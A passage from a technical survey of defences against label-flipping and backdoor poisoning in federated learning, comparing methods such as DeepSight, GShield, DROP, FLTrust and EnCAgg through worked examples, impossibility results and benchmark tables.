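A class that is common in the client's data usually has a high energy. The server squares the energies, divides each square by their sum, and counts the classes whose result exceeds a fraction of the largest result. The fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is greater. Since the same sum divides every square, a class counts if its energy exceeds the largest energy multiplied by the square root of this fraction. The threshold is therefore about 32% of the largest energy with ten classes, and 10% with 100 or more. Enlarging the update does not change the count, because it multiplies all the energies by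 the same number.

A client is suspicious if its count is at most half the median. Suppose there are ten classes and most clients have energies between 3 and 5 for all of them. These clients each have a count of ten, so the median is ten and the limit is five. A malicious client with an energy of 5 for the target class and 1 for each of the others has a count of one, so it is suspicious. In a test on network traffic with 70 honest and 30 poisoned updates, the honest updates had clearly higher counts.

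The server does not reject suspicious clients one by one. It first groups clients that seem to have similar data, using three kinds of evidence:

- the cosine distances between their bias updates
- their normalised update energies
- the change in the model's predictions on 20,000 random inputs, for which the server needs no real data.

For the third kind of evidence, the server divides the probability that the client's model gives a class by the probability that the shared model gives it, and averages this ratio over the inputs. A result of 1.3 for cats means that local training raised the probability of "cat" by an average of 30%, which suggests that the client had many examples labelled "cat". The server runs HDBSCAN on each kind of evidence and combines the resulting groups. It then rejects a whole group if the share of suspicious members is too high, and clips and averages the rest.

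This vote can protect an honest client that the count wrongly marked as suspicious, if its neighbours are not suspicious. It also makes DeepSight the only defence discussed so far that can accept several separate honest groups. With the biases in the low-digit and high-digit example, every honest client has a count of ten, so the server would keep the high-digit clients that Auror and FLAME reject.

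DeepSight would not catch the attackers in that example, however. They relabel one digit out of five, and their largest bias change is only three times as large as the others, so all ten classes still count, though only barely. DeepSight looks for data concentrated on the attacker's goal, but a plain label flip leaves a client with nearly as many different labels as before.

The method also assumes that honest clients have more varied labels than attackers. This is plausible for text, where few people write the same five words half the time, but much less plausible for images under strong label skew. An honest client that holds only cat images can have the same energies as the malicious client above. If most other clients hold all ten classes, the server marks it as suspicious. Grouping would tend to place it alone or with other clients that hold mostly cats, so the vote would not reverse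 that decision. If every client holds a single class, as in the single-digit example, all the counts are 1 and the server marks no clients as suspicious, not even the attackers.

### GShield: learning a baseline before the attack

The defences above have to decide in every round which clients look normal. *GShield* instead proposes learning this during an initial period with no attackers, which lasted 5, 10 or 15 rounds in its tests.

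In each of these safe rounds, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' final-layer gradients and divides the clients into two clusters with k-means. It keeps the larger and denser cluster, discards the rest as outliers or low-quality updates, and records the average μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in the cluster it kept. After the last safe round, it averages these values over all safe rounds and treats them as a normal distribution. From then on, it gives each client a similarity score sᵢ and accepts the client only if

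|sᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed limit. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, it would accept scores from 0.4 to 0.8. Clients can thus fail by being too similar as well as too different.

According to the paper, GShield needs neither prior knowledge of attackers nor assumptions about how data are distributed over clients. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the safe rounds, since the server has to know that nobody is attacking yet. The second conflicts with how GShield builds its baseline.

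Suppose only the 11 honest clients from the low-digit and high-digit example take part in the safe rounds. The similarity between two clients' biases is 1 if they have the same digits and −1 if they have different digits. K-means separates the seven low-digit clients from the four high-digit clients, and the server keeps the seven. This excludes every client with the digits 5 to 9 before any attack has begun, and the baseline describes only low-digit clients.

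When the two attackers join, the result depends on how the server calculates sᵢ, which the pseudocode does not specify. If sᵢ is the client's average similarity to all the others, the low-digit clients score 0.29, the attackers 0.27 and the high-digit clients −0.46. A limit that accepts the low-digit clients with any margin will probably accept the attackers too. GShield requires no knowledge of the clients' distributions, but most honest clients must have similar ones.

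The baseline could also become outdated, because the server learns it in the first few rounds, when the model changes quickly, and then uses it for the rest of the 50 or 100 rounds. The researchers mention updating it during training as future work.

GShield's tests used 50 clients, of which half took part in each round and 5% to 25% were malicious. All the non-IID data had a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, so the tests can't show how the method responds to different distributions. The attack was label flipping on four datasets: two of network traffic, one of clothing images and one of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of examples from the relabelled class that the model still recognised when 25% of clients were malicious and there were five safe rounds.

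| Data | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (CIC-Darknet2020) | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| Network traffic (CSE-CIC-IDS2018) | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Clothing | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield's advantage over FLAME is large on network traffic and moderate on images. Its overall scores also stayed high, so it evidently did not lose whole classes at this Dirichlet concentration. Under Dirichlet sampling, clients usually differ by degree and their classes overlap, so the server can reject some honest clients without losing the only examples of a class. A test with sharply separated groups of clients would be harder.

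The GShield comparison also omits plain averaging, so it is unclear how much damage the attack does without a defence. The other defences had no attack-free baseline to learn from, even though the same number of safe rounds preceded the attack in every case. The text reports an improvement of about 412% on clothing images with 25% malicious clients, but the results table gives 92.3% for GShield and 80.5% to 88.8% for the others.

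### DROP: clustering, penalties and a cleaned copy of the model

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) combines a clustering filter with two other steps, on the grounds that no filter will catch an attacker who poisons very little data.

The filter starts with each client in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union least increases the spread within groups. The same increase in spread determined which clients k-means merged in the Auror example. Syros and colleagues prefer this method to k-means partly because it doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance, but their server always stops merging at two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

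It therefore fails in the same way as Auror on the low-digit and high-digit example. Measured on the biases, the penalty is 0.12 for merging the attackers with the low-digit clients, 0.64 for merging them with the high-digit clients, and 1.02 for merging the two honest groups. The server chooses the merge with the lowest penalty, which puts the attackers and the low-digit clients in one group of nine and leaves the four high-digit clients in the other.

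The second step deals with rounds in which attackers happen to outnumber honest clients. Each client has a penalty score that starts at zero, rises by a fixed amount when the client is in the smaller group, and falls by a fixed amount when it isn't, but never below zero. The server can exclude a client with a high score even if nothing looks suspicious in the current round. Syros and colleagues put the chance of a malicious majority at about a third when 40% of all clients are malicious and 20 take part, but this is too high. Their bound shows only that the chance is at most about 66%, and they reach a third by subtracting this from 100%. Under the binomial distribution they assume, the chance is 13%, or 24% if ties count, so the problem is still real.

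Keeping scores across rounds corrects mistakes that vary from round to round, but label skew can cause the same mistake every time. If all 13 clients took part in each round, the high-digit clients would accumulate penalties until the server permanently excluded them.

The third step is knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to copy another model's outputs. The server generates artificial images, averages the class scores that the accepted clients' models give them, and trains a clean copy of the shared model to reproduce these averages. The generated images are unlikely to contain the backdoor trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. Distillation wouldn't remove a label flip, because that attack affects the ordinary images the copy is supposed to learn from. Syros and colleagues tested only backdoors.

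To generate useful images, the server needs a small set of clean examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. DROP, like FLTrust, therefore relies on outside information as well as the clients' updates.

Syros and colleagues tested DROP on IID data with ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes, chosen because a backdoor succeeded at least 85% of the time in each without a defence. In every test, 20% of the clients were malicious and poisoned 1.25% of their data. DROP kept the attack success rate at or below 5.5% in all ten, but accuracy fell to between 63% and 81%, compared with 83% to 89% without a defence.

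A version without distillation relies on clustering and penalties alone. On IID CIFAR-10 data, its attack success rate was 0.1% when attackers poisoned 2.5% of their data, but 91.3% when they poisoned 1.25%. Auror's detection also dropped sharply when attackers poisoned less data.

The results changed completely on non-IID data. The table shows attack success rates and accuracy when attackers poisoned 1.25% of their data. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

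| Dirichlet concentration | CIFAR-10, no defence: attack success | CIFAR-10, DROP: attack success | CIFAR-10, DROP: accuracy | CIFAR-10, FLAME: attack success | CIFAR-10, FLAME: accuracy | EMNIST, DROP: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 88.7% | 69.3% | 0.4% | 59.4% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 93.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 80.6% | 72.4% | 31.5% | 82.3% | 1.8% |
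| IID | 85.5% | 1.3% | 76.1% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 0.8% |

On EMNIST, the attack success rate against DROP rises gradually as the data become more skewed, as expected. On CIFAR-10, it jumps from 1.3% on IID data to 80.6% at a concentration of 100. Syros and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is harder because images within a class vary more.

Label skew can hardly explain that jump. If the concentration applies to each class, a value of 100 makes class shares vary by about one percentage point, almost exactly as much as dividing 50,000 images among 50 clients at random. The two splits should therefore be nearly equivalent, and the difference may come from variation between runs or some other detail of how the data were split. DROP's failure at concentrations of 1 and 10 is still a serious result, but the good figure for IID data may be less reliable than it looks.

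With FLAME at a concentration of 10, no attack succeeded, but the model was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes. At a concentration of 1, the model was 59% accurate, compared with 86% without a defence. Syros and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to overly aggressive clipping by FLAME. The worked example suggests the filter could also have lowered accuracy by rejecting honest clients, but they don't report which clients it rejected.

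### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these defences with Auror and FoolsGold. The last column includes any tests by other researchers described above.

| Defence | Pattern | Grouping rule | Remaining assumption | Splits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | Individual parameters with a wide gap | K-means with two clusters; distrust the smaller | Most clients are honest and hold a similar mix of classes | IID |
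| FoolsGold | Direction of summed final-layer updates | Lower weight for a close match | Honest clients differ from one another; attackers do not act alone | One class per client, and mixtures up to IID |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Output parameters of one class, reduced to two numbers | Visual separation on a plot | Honest updates for that class are alike | IID |
| FL-Defender | Profiles of final-layer similarity | Weight by closeness to the median; none for the bottom quarter | At most 20% attackers; honest clients have similar profiles | IID; concentration 1 |
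| SignGuard | Shares of parameters that rise, fall or stay the same | Mean shift; keep the largest group | The largest group is honest, and poisoning changes the shares | IID; data partly sorted by class |
| FLAME | Cosine distance | HDBSCAN; keep one group with over half of the clients | Over half of the clients are honest and close together | Concentrations 0.5, 1, 10 and 100; IID |
| DeepSight | Variety of labels, estimated from the final layer | HDBSCAN on three kinds of evidence, then a vote in each group | Honest clients have more varied labels than attackers | Network traffic and text |
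| GShield | Final-layer cosine similarity | K-means in safe rounds, then a fixed range | The first rounds are free of attacks; most honest clients are alike | Concentration 0.5 |
| DROP | Distance between whole updates | Merge into two groups; penalise the smaller | Honest clients are usually in the larger group; the server has some clean data | Concentrations 1, 10 and 100; IID |

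## What updates alone cannot reveal, and what outside information adds

Each of these defences makes an assumption about honest clients and fails when that assumption is wrong. Better clustering cannot remove the need for such an assumption, because two situations can produce identical updates but require different decisions.

### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose ten people train a shared spam filter, and all of them receive the same newsletters. Seven label the newsletters as spam and three label them as wanted.

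In the first world, the three work for the company that sends the newsletters and mislabel them on purpose. The other seven are honest, so the filter should block the newsletters.

In the second world, the three really want the newsletters. Three of the other seven are attackers who work for a competitor and want to suppress the newsletters. That leaves seven honest people, three who want the newsletters and four who do not. A filter trained only on their data would give a newsletter a 3/7 (43%) probability of being wanted.

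The argument has four premises:

1. The server decides using only the updates.
2. The same data, starting model and training program produce the same updates, whatever the client's motives.
3. As far as the server knows, either world could be the real one.
4. The correct model differs between the two worlds.

The first two premises imply that the server does the same thing in both worlds, and the other two imply that this is a mistake in at least one of them. If the server removes the three people who want the newsletters, it is right in the first world but excludes three honest clients in the second. If it keeps everyone, it accepts three attackers in both. The correct probability is 0 in one world and 0.43 in the other, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.21 in one of them. Knowing that exactly three clients are malicious would not help, since that is true in both worlds.

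### Do histories, weaker attacks or agreed labels help?

Several defences keep a record of each client's behaviour over many rounds. This helps against chance variation, but it cannot distinguish the two worlds if the first round's updates are the same in both. The server then produces the same new model in both worlds, so the clients send the same updates in the second round, and so on in every later round. A server that makes random choices makes each choice with the same probability in both worlds. The server could use the record to detect an attacker who changes behaviour partway through, although honest people's preferences can change too.

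Another objection is that poisoned data can produce only certain updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove such a limit for softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. If all input values are non-negative, as pixel values are, the gradient from a client with poisoned labels can differ from the average honest gradient by at most

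2√K × (length of the longest average input vector of any client)

where K is the number of classes. This caps the damage, but it does not identify the attackers. In the spam example they only mislabel emails, so their updates already respect any such limit.

The third premise is easier to challenge. People may disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, but hardly anyone would call a clear handwritten 7 an 8. If the server knows that all honest clients use labels in the same way, it can rule out the second world. It still has to infer from an update that a client labelled images of 7s as 8s. In the earlier single-digit example, the server could not tell this from the biases. It might be able to tell from the weights, but only if it knows how correctly labelled 7s and 8s change this particular model. It could learn that from clean examples or from clients it already trusts.

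Agreed labels also do nothing against an attacker who copies an honest client. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) describes a "mimic" attack in which all the malicious clients send the same update as one honest client. Nothing in those updates is wrong, but the server counts one client's data several times and gives everyone else's less weight.

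### How large the unavoidable error is

Karimireddy and colleagues measure how much honest clients differ by the mean squared distance of their gradients from the average honest gradient. They assume that this never exceeds a limit ζ²:

(1/|G|) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ ζ²  for every model w

Here G is the set of honest clients, fᵢ is client i's training error and f is the average of these errors over G. ζ² is close to zero when the data are IID and the datasets are large, and label skew raises it.

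The spam example shows how ζ² limits accuracy. Let the model have one parameter w, the probability that a newsletter is wanted. Client i's error is ½(w − aᵢ)², where aᵢ is 1 if the client labels newsletters as wanted and 0 otherwise, so the gradient is w − aᵢ. Write δ for the share of malicious clients and p = δ/(1 − δ) for the share of honest clients in the second world who want newsletters. The honest gradients there have a mean squared distance of p(1 − p) from their average, which we can take as ζ². The correct answers in the two worlds are 0 and p, so the best compromise is p/2. It leaves a squared gradient of

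p²/4 = (ζ²/4) × δ/(1 − 2δ)

With three malicious clients out of ten, δ is 0.3, ζ² is 0.245 and the result is 0.046, the square of the 0.21 above.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version for honest clients with smooth, bowl-shaped error functions whose curvature is at least μ. For any training algorithm, there is a set of clients, at least a share 1 − δ of them honest, for which the expected squared gradient of the honest error at the final model is at least a constant times δζ². For the same clients, the honest error exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times δζ²/μ. These bounds hold however long the algorithm runs.

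The theorem rules out any method that finds the best honest model for every possible set of clients when some are malicious and the honest ones differ. It describes the worst case, so a particular dataset with the same ζ² may cause less error. Its constant is also unspecified, so nobody can use it to predict a particular model's accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues also give an algorithm whose remaining error is of order δζ², so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

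They find a way around it for large models by assuming that the honest gradients differ by at most B²‖∇f(w)‖² on average, instead of by a fixed ζ². Under this assumption, when the average honest gradient is zero, every honest client's gradient is zero too, so one model fits all the honest clients. If B² is small enough for the given share of attackers, training can approach such a model. A network with millions of parameters may well fit everyone's cats and dogs, but no classifier can fit two opposite labels for the same newsletter, so the assumption excludes the second world.

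The guarantee also concerns average error on honest data. A backdoor can leave that error unchanged, and Karimireddy and colleagues say they do not address attacks on a particular subtask.

### When no method can give a guarantee

The usual limit for robust training is that fewer than half of the clients may be malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the limit can be much lower when clients differ. They combine the two kinds of variation above and assume that the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their average is at most

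G² + B²‖∇f(w)‖²

G² (in their notation a number, not the set of honest clients) covers disagreement that remains at the best honest model. B² describes how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. Let m of the n clients be malicious, with m below n/2. For smooth, strongly convex average errors and G above zero, they prove that a method can guarantee a finite error only if

m/n < 1/(2 + B²)

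Even then, the guaranteed gap between the final error and the minimum cannot be smaller than

(G² / 8μ) × m / (n − (2 + B²)m)

The threshold 1/(2 + B²), called the breakdown point, is 50% when B² is 0, 25% when B² is 2 and 10% when B² is 8. The proof again compares two worlds with the same clients but a different honest group. Above the breakdown point, the best models for the two groups can be arbitrarily far apart, so no single model can be close to both.

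Allouah and colleagues illustrate this with ten honest clients that each hold data for one digit, and one to nine malicious clients that reverse their gradients. All four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. That fits the theorem if B² is about 2 or more, but it is weaker evidence than the proof, because an untested rule might have worked and the attack was model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

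Label poisoning may only be able to cause a limited amount of error. If the poisoned gradients stay within a fixed distance of the honest average, even plain averaging has a finite error, no matter what share of clients is malicious.

### Bucketing

Many robust rules do worse than these limits require because they choose a typical update and ignore the rest. Suppose there is no attack and nine honest clients send values for one parameter, five of them +1 and four of them −1. The average is 0.11, but the median is +1, the same as it would be without the four clients that sent −1.

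Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to mix clients before applying the rule:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into buckets of s clients.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the median, or another robust rule, to the bucket averages.

With s = 3, the nine values might fall into buckets of (+1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1). Their averages are 0.33, −0.33 and 0.33, so the median is 0.33. The median is 0.33 in 79% of all possible shuffles and −0.33 in the other 21%. Both values are much closer than +1 to the mean of 0.11, and repeated shuffling lets both groups influence the result over time.

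However, one attacker can spoil a whole bucket's average. If two of the nine clients are malicious, they land in different buckets 75% of the time. They then control two of the three averages and can set the median to almost anything. Without buckets, two attackers out of nine could not push the median outside the range of the honest values. In general, buckets of s clients divide the variation between honest inputs by s but can multiply the share of malicious inputs by s. Karimireddy and colleagues found that buckets of two were sufficient in most tests. When digit data were unevenly distributed across clients and there were no attackers, buckets of two raised the median rule's accuracy from 80% to 96%.

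Bucketing is not designed to identify attackers. A server that sees only bucket averages could not use Auror to decide which client to remove, and it still could not tell the two spam worlds apart.

### When plain averaging beats robust rules

Robust rules are designed for clients that can send any update. A client that only mislabels data is less dangerous, and Peng and colleagues show that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules against such clients.

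They use two distances. ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and A is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and that average. If a share δ of the clients is poisoned, averaging everyone gives

honest average + δ × (poisoned average − honest average)

so poisoning moves the result by at most δA. A robust rule comes with a different kind of guarantee, that its result lies within ρξ of the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove that ρ cannot be smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ), or than 1 if that is less.

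With one poisoned client in ten, the smallest possible ρ is 0.125. If honest clients are nearly alike, with ξ = 0.05 and A = 1, averaging may be off by up to 0.1, while an ideal robust rule would be off by at most about 0.006. If honest clients differ as much as the poisoned one does, so that ξ and A are both 1, the error limits are 0.1 for averaging and 0.125 for the ideal robust rule.

Over a full training run, the average squared gradient provably settles at no more than a constant times δ²A² with averaging and ρ²ξ² with a robust rule. A two-world argument, in which the attackers change only labels, shows that any method that does not know which clients are honest can be forced to an error of order δ² × min(A², ξ²). Averaging is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when A is no larger than about ξ. Softmax regression meets this condition when each honest client has its own single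 class and the inputs have similar sizes.

The title of their paper is a stronger claim than the theorems support. A better guarantee does not ensure a better result on every dataset, and two of the three robust rules they analyse also match the best possible order when few clients are poisoned.

Their experimental results are also mixed. Ten clients trained a small network on MNIST, and one of them flipped labels by changing each digit b to 9 − b. The table compares the test accuracy of averaging and LFighter, a defence by Jebreel and colleagues that clusters final-layer gradients, when the malicious client flipped none, 80% or all of its labels.

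| Dirichlet concentration | No flips: averaging | No flips: LFighter | 80% flipped: averaging | 80% flipped: LFighter | All flipped: averaging | All flipped: LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 91.7% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.7% | 86.2% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
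| 0.03 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 91.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | 94.6% | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 81.6% |

When no labels were flipped, LFighter scored up to nine points lower than averaging, probably because it discarded honest updates. When all labels were flipped, it scored about eight to eleven points higher than averaging at concentrations from 0.1 to 0.03. At 0.03, the better choice depended on whether the attacker flipped 80% or all of the labels, information a server would not have.

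In a more extreme split, each of the ten clients held one digit. The poisoned client had every image of its digit, so there were no honest examples of that digit to learn from under any rule. Averaging did best, but none of the methods matched the accuracy of training without an attack.

Both the theorems and these tests concern overall performance, which can hide a collapse in accuracy on a single class, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' attack on the dog class.

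### FLTrust: a small clean dataset

The server can tell the two worlds apart if it has information that differs between them. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives it a small set of correctly labelled examples, called the root dataset. About 100 examples can be enough, so the operator can pay people to label them.

In each round, the server trains on the root dataset just as a client would and obtains its own update, Δ₀. It gives client i a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the two updates, or zero if the similarity is negative:

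TSᵢ = max(0, (Δᵢ · Δ₀) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δ₀‖))

It then rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

w_new = w + α × Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

where α is the server's learning rate. Clients with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 would get two thirds, one third and none of the weight. Rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by enlarging its update.

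FLTrust works without an honest majority, but it needs a root dataset that represents the honest clients' data and labels examples the same way. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the final error for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover label skew. They also report that the method works in practice if the root dataset is not too different from the clients' overall data.

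In the low-digit and high-digit example, the defence would fail badly if the root dataset contained only the digits 0 to 4. When updates are compared by their biases, those from the honest high-digit clients have a similarity of −1 to the server's update and get no weight, while those from the attackers have a similarity of 0.75.

Even a balanced root dataset can favour an attacker over an honest client. Suppose, as a simplification, that images of the ten digits push the model in ten perpendicular directions with equal strength, and that a wrong label reverses the push. An honest client with only 7s then has a similarity of 0.32 to the balanced server update. An attacker that holds all ten digits and mislabels only its 1s has a similarity of 0.8, because nine tenths of its data are correct.

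In the spam example, the operator decides what counts as spam by labelling the root dataset. If its staff label newsletters as spam, the server will tend to give less weight to updates from people who want them, whether or not those people are attackers.

### Letting clients test one another's models

Clients already hold labelled data, so Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, ask them to do the checking. A round works as follows:

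1. The server averages small groups of updates to make several sub-models.
2. It sends each sub-model to a few clients that did not contribute to it.
3. These clients test it on their own data and report, for each class, whether it performs acceptably.
4. The server reduces the weight of sub-models that clients report as suspicious.

If r of e testers report a problem, with r at least 1, the weight is

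max(0, v × (1 − 4(r − 1)² / (e − 2)²))

Zhao and colleagues set v to 0.5. With six testers, one report halves a sub-model's weight, two reduce it to 0.375 and three remove the sub-model. Testers send only yes-or-no answers, so a malicious client cannot promote a poisoned sub-model by reporting a very large score.

For non-IID data, each client first tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, and the server assigns tests accordingly. A client with 7s can then notice that a sub-model mistakes 7s for 8s, even if the poisoned update looked ordinary. The defence therefore needs enough honest testers for each class who agree on its labels, but it no longer needs honest clients to send similar updates.

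Zhao and colleagues calculate that with ten malicious clients out of 100 and three random testers, the chance that a sub-model contains one poisoned update and goes only to malicious testers is 0.0003. That figure does not apply to rare classes. Suppose only four honest clients hold a class and all ten malicious clients claim to hold it. If one malicious client contributed to the sub-model and none of the four honest clients did, the server chooses three testers from nine malicious and four honest clients. All three are malicious 29% of the time, and at least two are malicious 80% of the time. Two false reports are also enough to make the server discard an honest sub-model and every update in it.

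Testing cannot resolve a real disagreement over labels either. In both spam worlds, the same three people would report that the filter wrongly blocks newsletters, so the server would receive the same reports as well as the same updates. Testers may also miss a backdoor if none of their inputs contain the trigger.

### EnCAgg: a few clients known to be honest

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two honest clients, and at most half of all the honest ones. It uses them to decide which cluster to trust:

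1. The server reduces all updates to two numbers each with principal component analysis.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and picks one of the shorter ones as the clustering radius. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the default setting picks the second shortest.
3. It runs DBSCAN, a density method that joins clients through chains of neighbours within this radius.
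4. It trusts the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius. If they are in no cluster, it normally chooses the nearest one. It drops members that are too far from every known honest client.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted cluster. The server clusters again, so that these points can connect isolated honest clients to the group.
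6. It averages the real updates in the final cluster and discards the artificial points.

EnCAgg relies on the known clients instead of an honest majority. With up to 60% of clients malicious, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80% under all three attacks in the main comparison. However, these were model poisoning attacks, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe no label-skewed split of the image data. The results therefore do not show how EnCAgg handles mislabelled data when honest clients hold different classes.

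The method also assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones by more than honest updates differ from each other. This assumption fails in the low-digit and high-digit example. If the known clients hold low digits, their biases are 0.28 away from the attackers' biases and 0.63 away from those of the honest high-digit clients, so any distance limit that admits the high-digit clients also admits the attackers.

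Adding known clients from the high-digit group might not help. A short radius keeps the two honest groups apart, and the server trusts only one cluster, so it could reject clients already known to be honest.

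## What comparative tests show on IID and non-IID data

People who design a defence usually choose the attacks, data and settings used to test it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The FLPoison benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 17 defences, including Auror and FoolsGold, against the same 15 attacks.

### How FLPoison works

Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, and trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They used both FedSGD and FedOpt, and divided the data among clients either evenly or by Dirichlet sampling with a concentration of 0.5. Every client took part in every round. Running each attack against each defence under all these conditions gave 2,040 combinations.

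If the concentration applies to each class, one class's share of a client's data has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across clients, slightly more than the 10-point shift from a plain label flip.

Seven of the attacks count as data poisoning in the benchmark. One is label flipping and six are backdoors, five of which also manipulate the training process or the update, for example by enlarging the update. Malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training images. Each defence's published score is an average over all seven attacks, so it mostly reflects performance against backdoors and does not show how well the defence handled label flipping alone.

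### Auror and FoolsGold

Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the average accuracy under the same attacks.

| Dataset and scheme | Data | Plain averaging | Auror | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | IID | 77.7% / 95.2% | 13.4% / 84.7% | 58.4% / 69.6% |
| MNIST, FedSGD | Non-IID | 62.5% / 94.7% | 67.7% / 94.6% | 21.7% / 62.4% |
| MNIST, FedOpt | IID | 90.9% / 85.0% | 19.1% / 98.3% | 76.0% / 42.6% |
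| MNIST, FedOpt | Non-IID | 75.7% / 83.6% | 68.4% / 84.2% | 35.5% / 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | IID | 72.2% / 65.9% | 8.7% / 65.7% | did not run |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | Non-IID | 62.0% / 55.0% | 22.8% / 44.3% | did not run |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | IID | 41.6% / 66.5% | 17.9% / 75.5% | did not run |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | Non-IID | 55.8% / 69.5% | 56.7% / 74.2% | did not run |

Auror more than halved attack success in all four IID settings, but it gave almost no protection in three of the four non-IID settings. In those three, attack success stayed within about seven points of plain averaging, and accuracy was about the same or higher. Stronger attacks cannot explain the loss of protection on MNIST, because undefended attacks succeeded less often on the non-IID data.

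The exception is CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, where Auror still cut attack success from 62.0% to 22.8%. But accuracy fell to 44.3%, almost 11 points below plain averaging, so the server may have removed many honest clients along with the attackers.

Zhang and colleagues list Auror among the more robust defences on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate against it was 26.5%, but the rate ranged from 8.7% to 56.7% across settings. Auror also lost ten points of accuracy on IID MNIST data under FedSGD. Removing a few honest clients does little harm on IID data, so the loss probably has another cause.

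The attack success rate against FoolsGold moved in the opposite direction, as the defence's assumption about honest clients would predict. It fell from 58.4% on IID data to 21.7% on non-IID data under FedSGD, and from 76.0% to 35.5% under FedOpt. These drops are much less impressive given the model's accuracy. With non-IID data and FedOpt, it classified only a quarter of the digits correctly, and a model that gets most inputs wrong may avoid the attacker's chosen answer simply by giving a different wrong one.

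The attacks cause at least part of that damage. On IID MNIST data under FedOpt, accuracy without an attack averaged 98.5% across 18 methods (plain averaging and 17 defences, including FoolsGold). FoolsGold must therefore have reached at least 73%, because none of the other methods could exceed 100%. Under data poisoning it reached 42.6%. FoolsGold compares the directions of updates but does not limit their length, so an enlarged update can ruin the model if FoolsGold does not reduce its weight.

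FoolsGold did better against the benchmark's eight model poisoning attacks. With non-IID MNIST data and FedSGD, a setting close to the one Fung and colleagues designed it for, it averaged 81.1% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging and 50.8% for Auror. Under FedOpt, its accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 56.5% for plain averaging.

### Do other defences lose as much?

Krum is a defence that doesn't use clustering. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and applies only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum instead averages several updates with small totals. The next two tables compare both methods with bucketing, FLTrust and later clustering defences. Each cell again gives attack success, then accuracy.

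| MNIST | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11.7% / 94.5% | 39.0% / 75.7% | 20.0% / 96.8% | 45.8% / 86.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.8% / 96.4% | 44.4% / 81.6% | 19.0% / 98.1% | 54.6% / 94.8% |
| SignGuard | 10.0% / 95.7% | 54.9% / 93.3% | 26.0% / 98.6% | 43.6% / 96.9% |
| DeepSight | 26.1% / 96.1% | 39.2% / 93.9% | 23.5% / 98.0% | 54.0% / 96.6% |
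| FLAME | 11.8% / 97.0% | 30.3% / 88.5% | 6.3% / 98.8% | 40.3% / 96.8% |
| Bucketing | 88.1% / 45.3% | 64.1% / 39.9% | 85.2% / 57.7% | 87.3% / 50.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.1% / 97.4% | 20.4% / 89.5% | 21.0% / 97.9% | 13.8% / 91.9% |

| CIFAR-10 | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.2% / 72.6% | 9.4% / 44.6% | 7.9% / 75.0% | 10.5% / 55.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.1% / 73.7% | 8.8% / 52.0% | 8.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 71.9% |
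| SignGuard | 36.8% / 73.7% | 42.6% / 50.5% | 33.8% / 77.1% | 35.9% / 75.6% |
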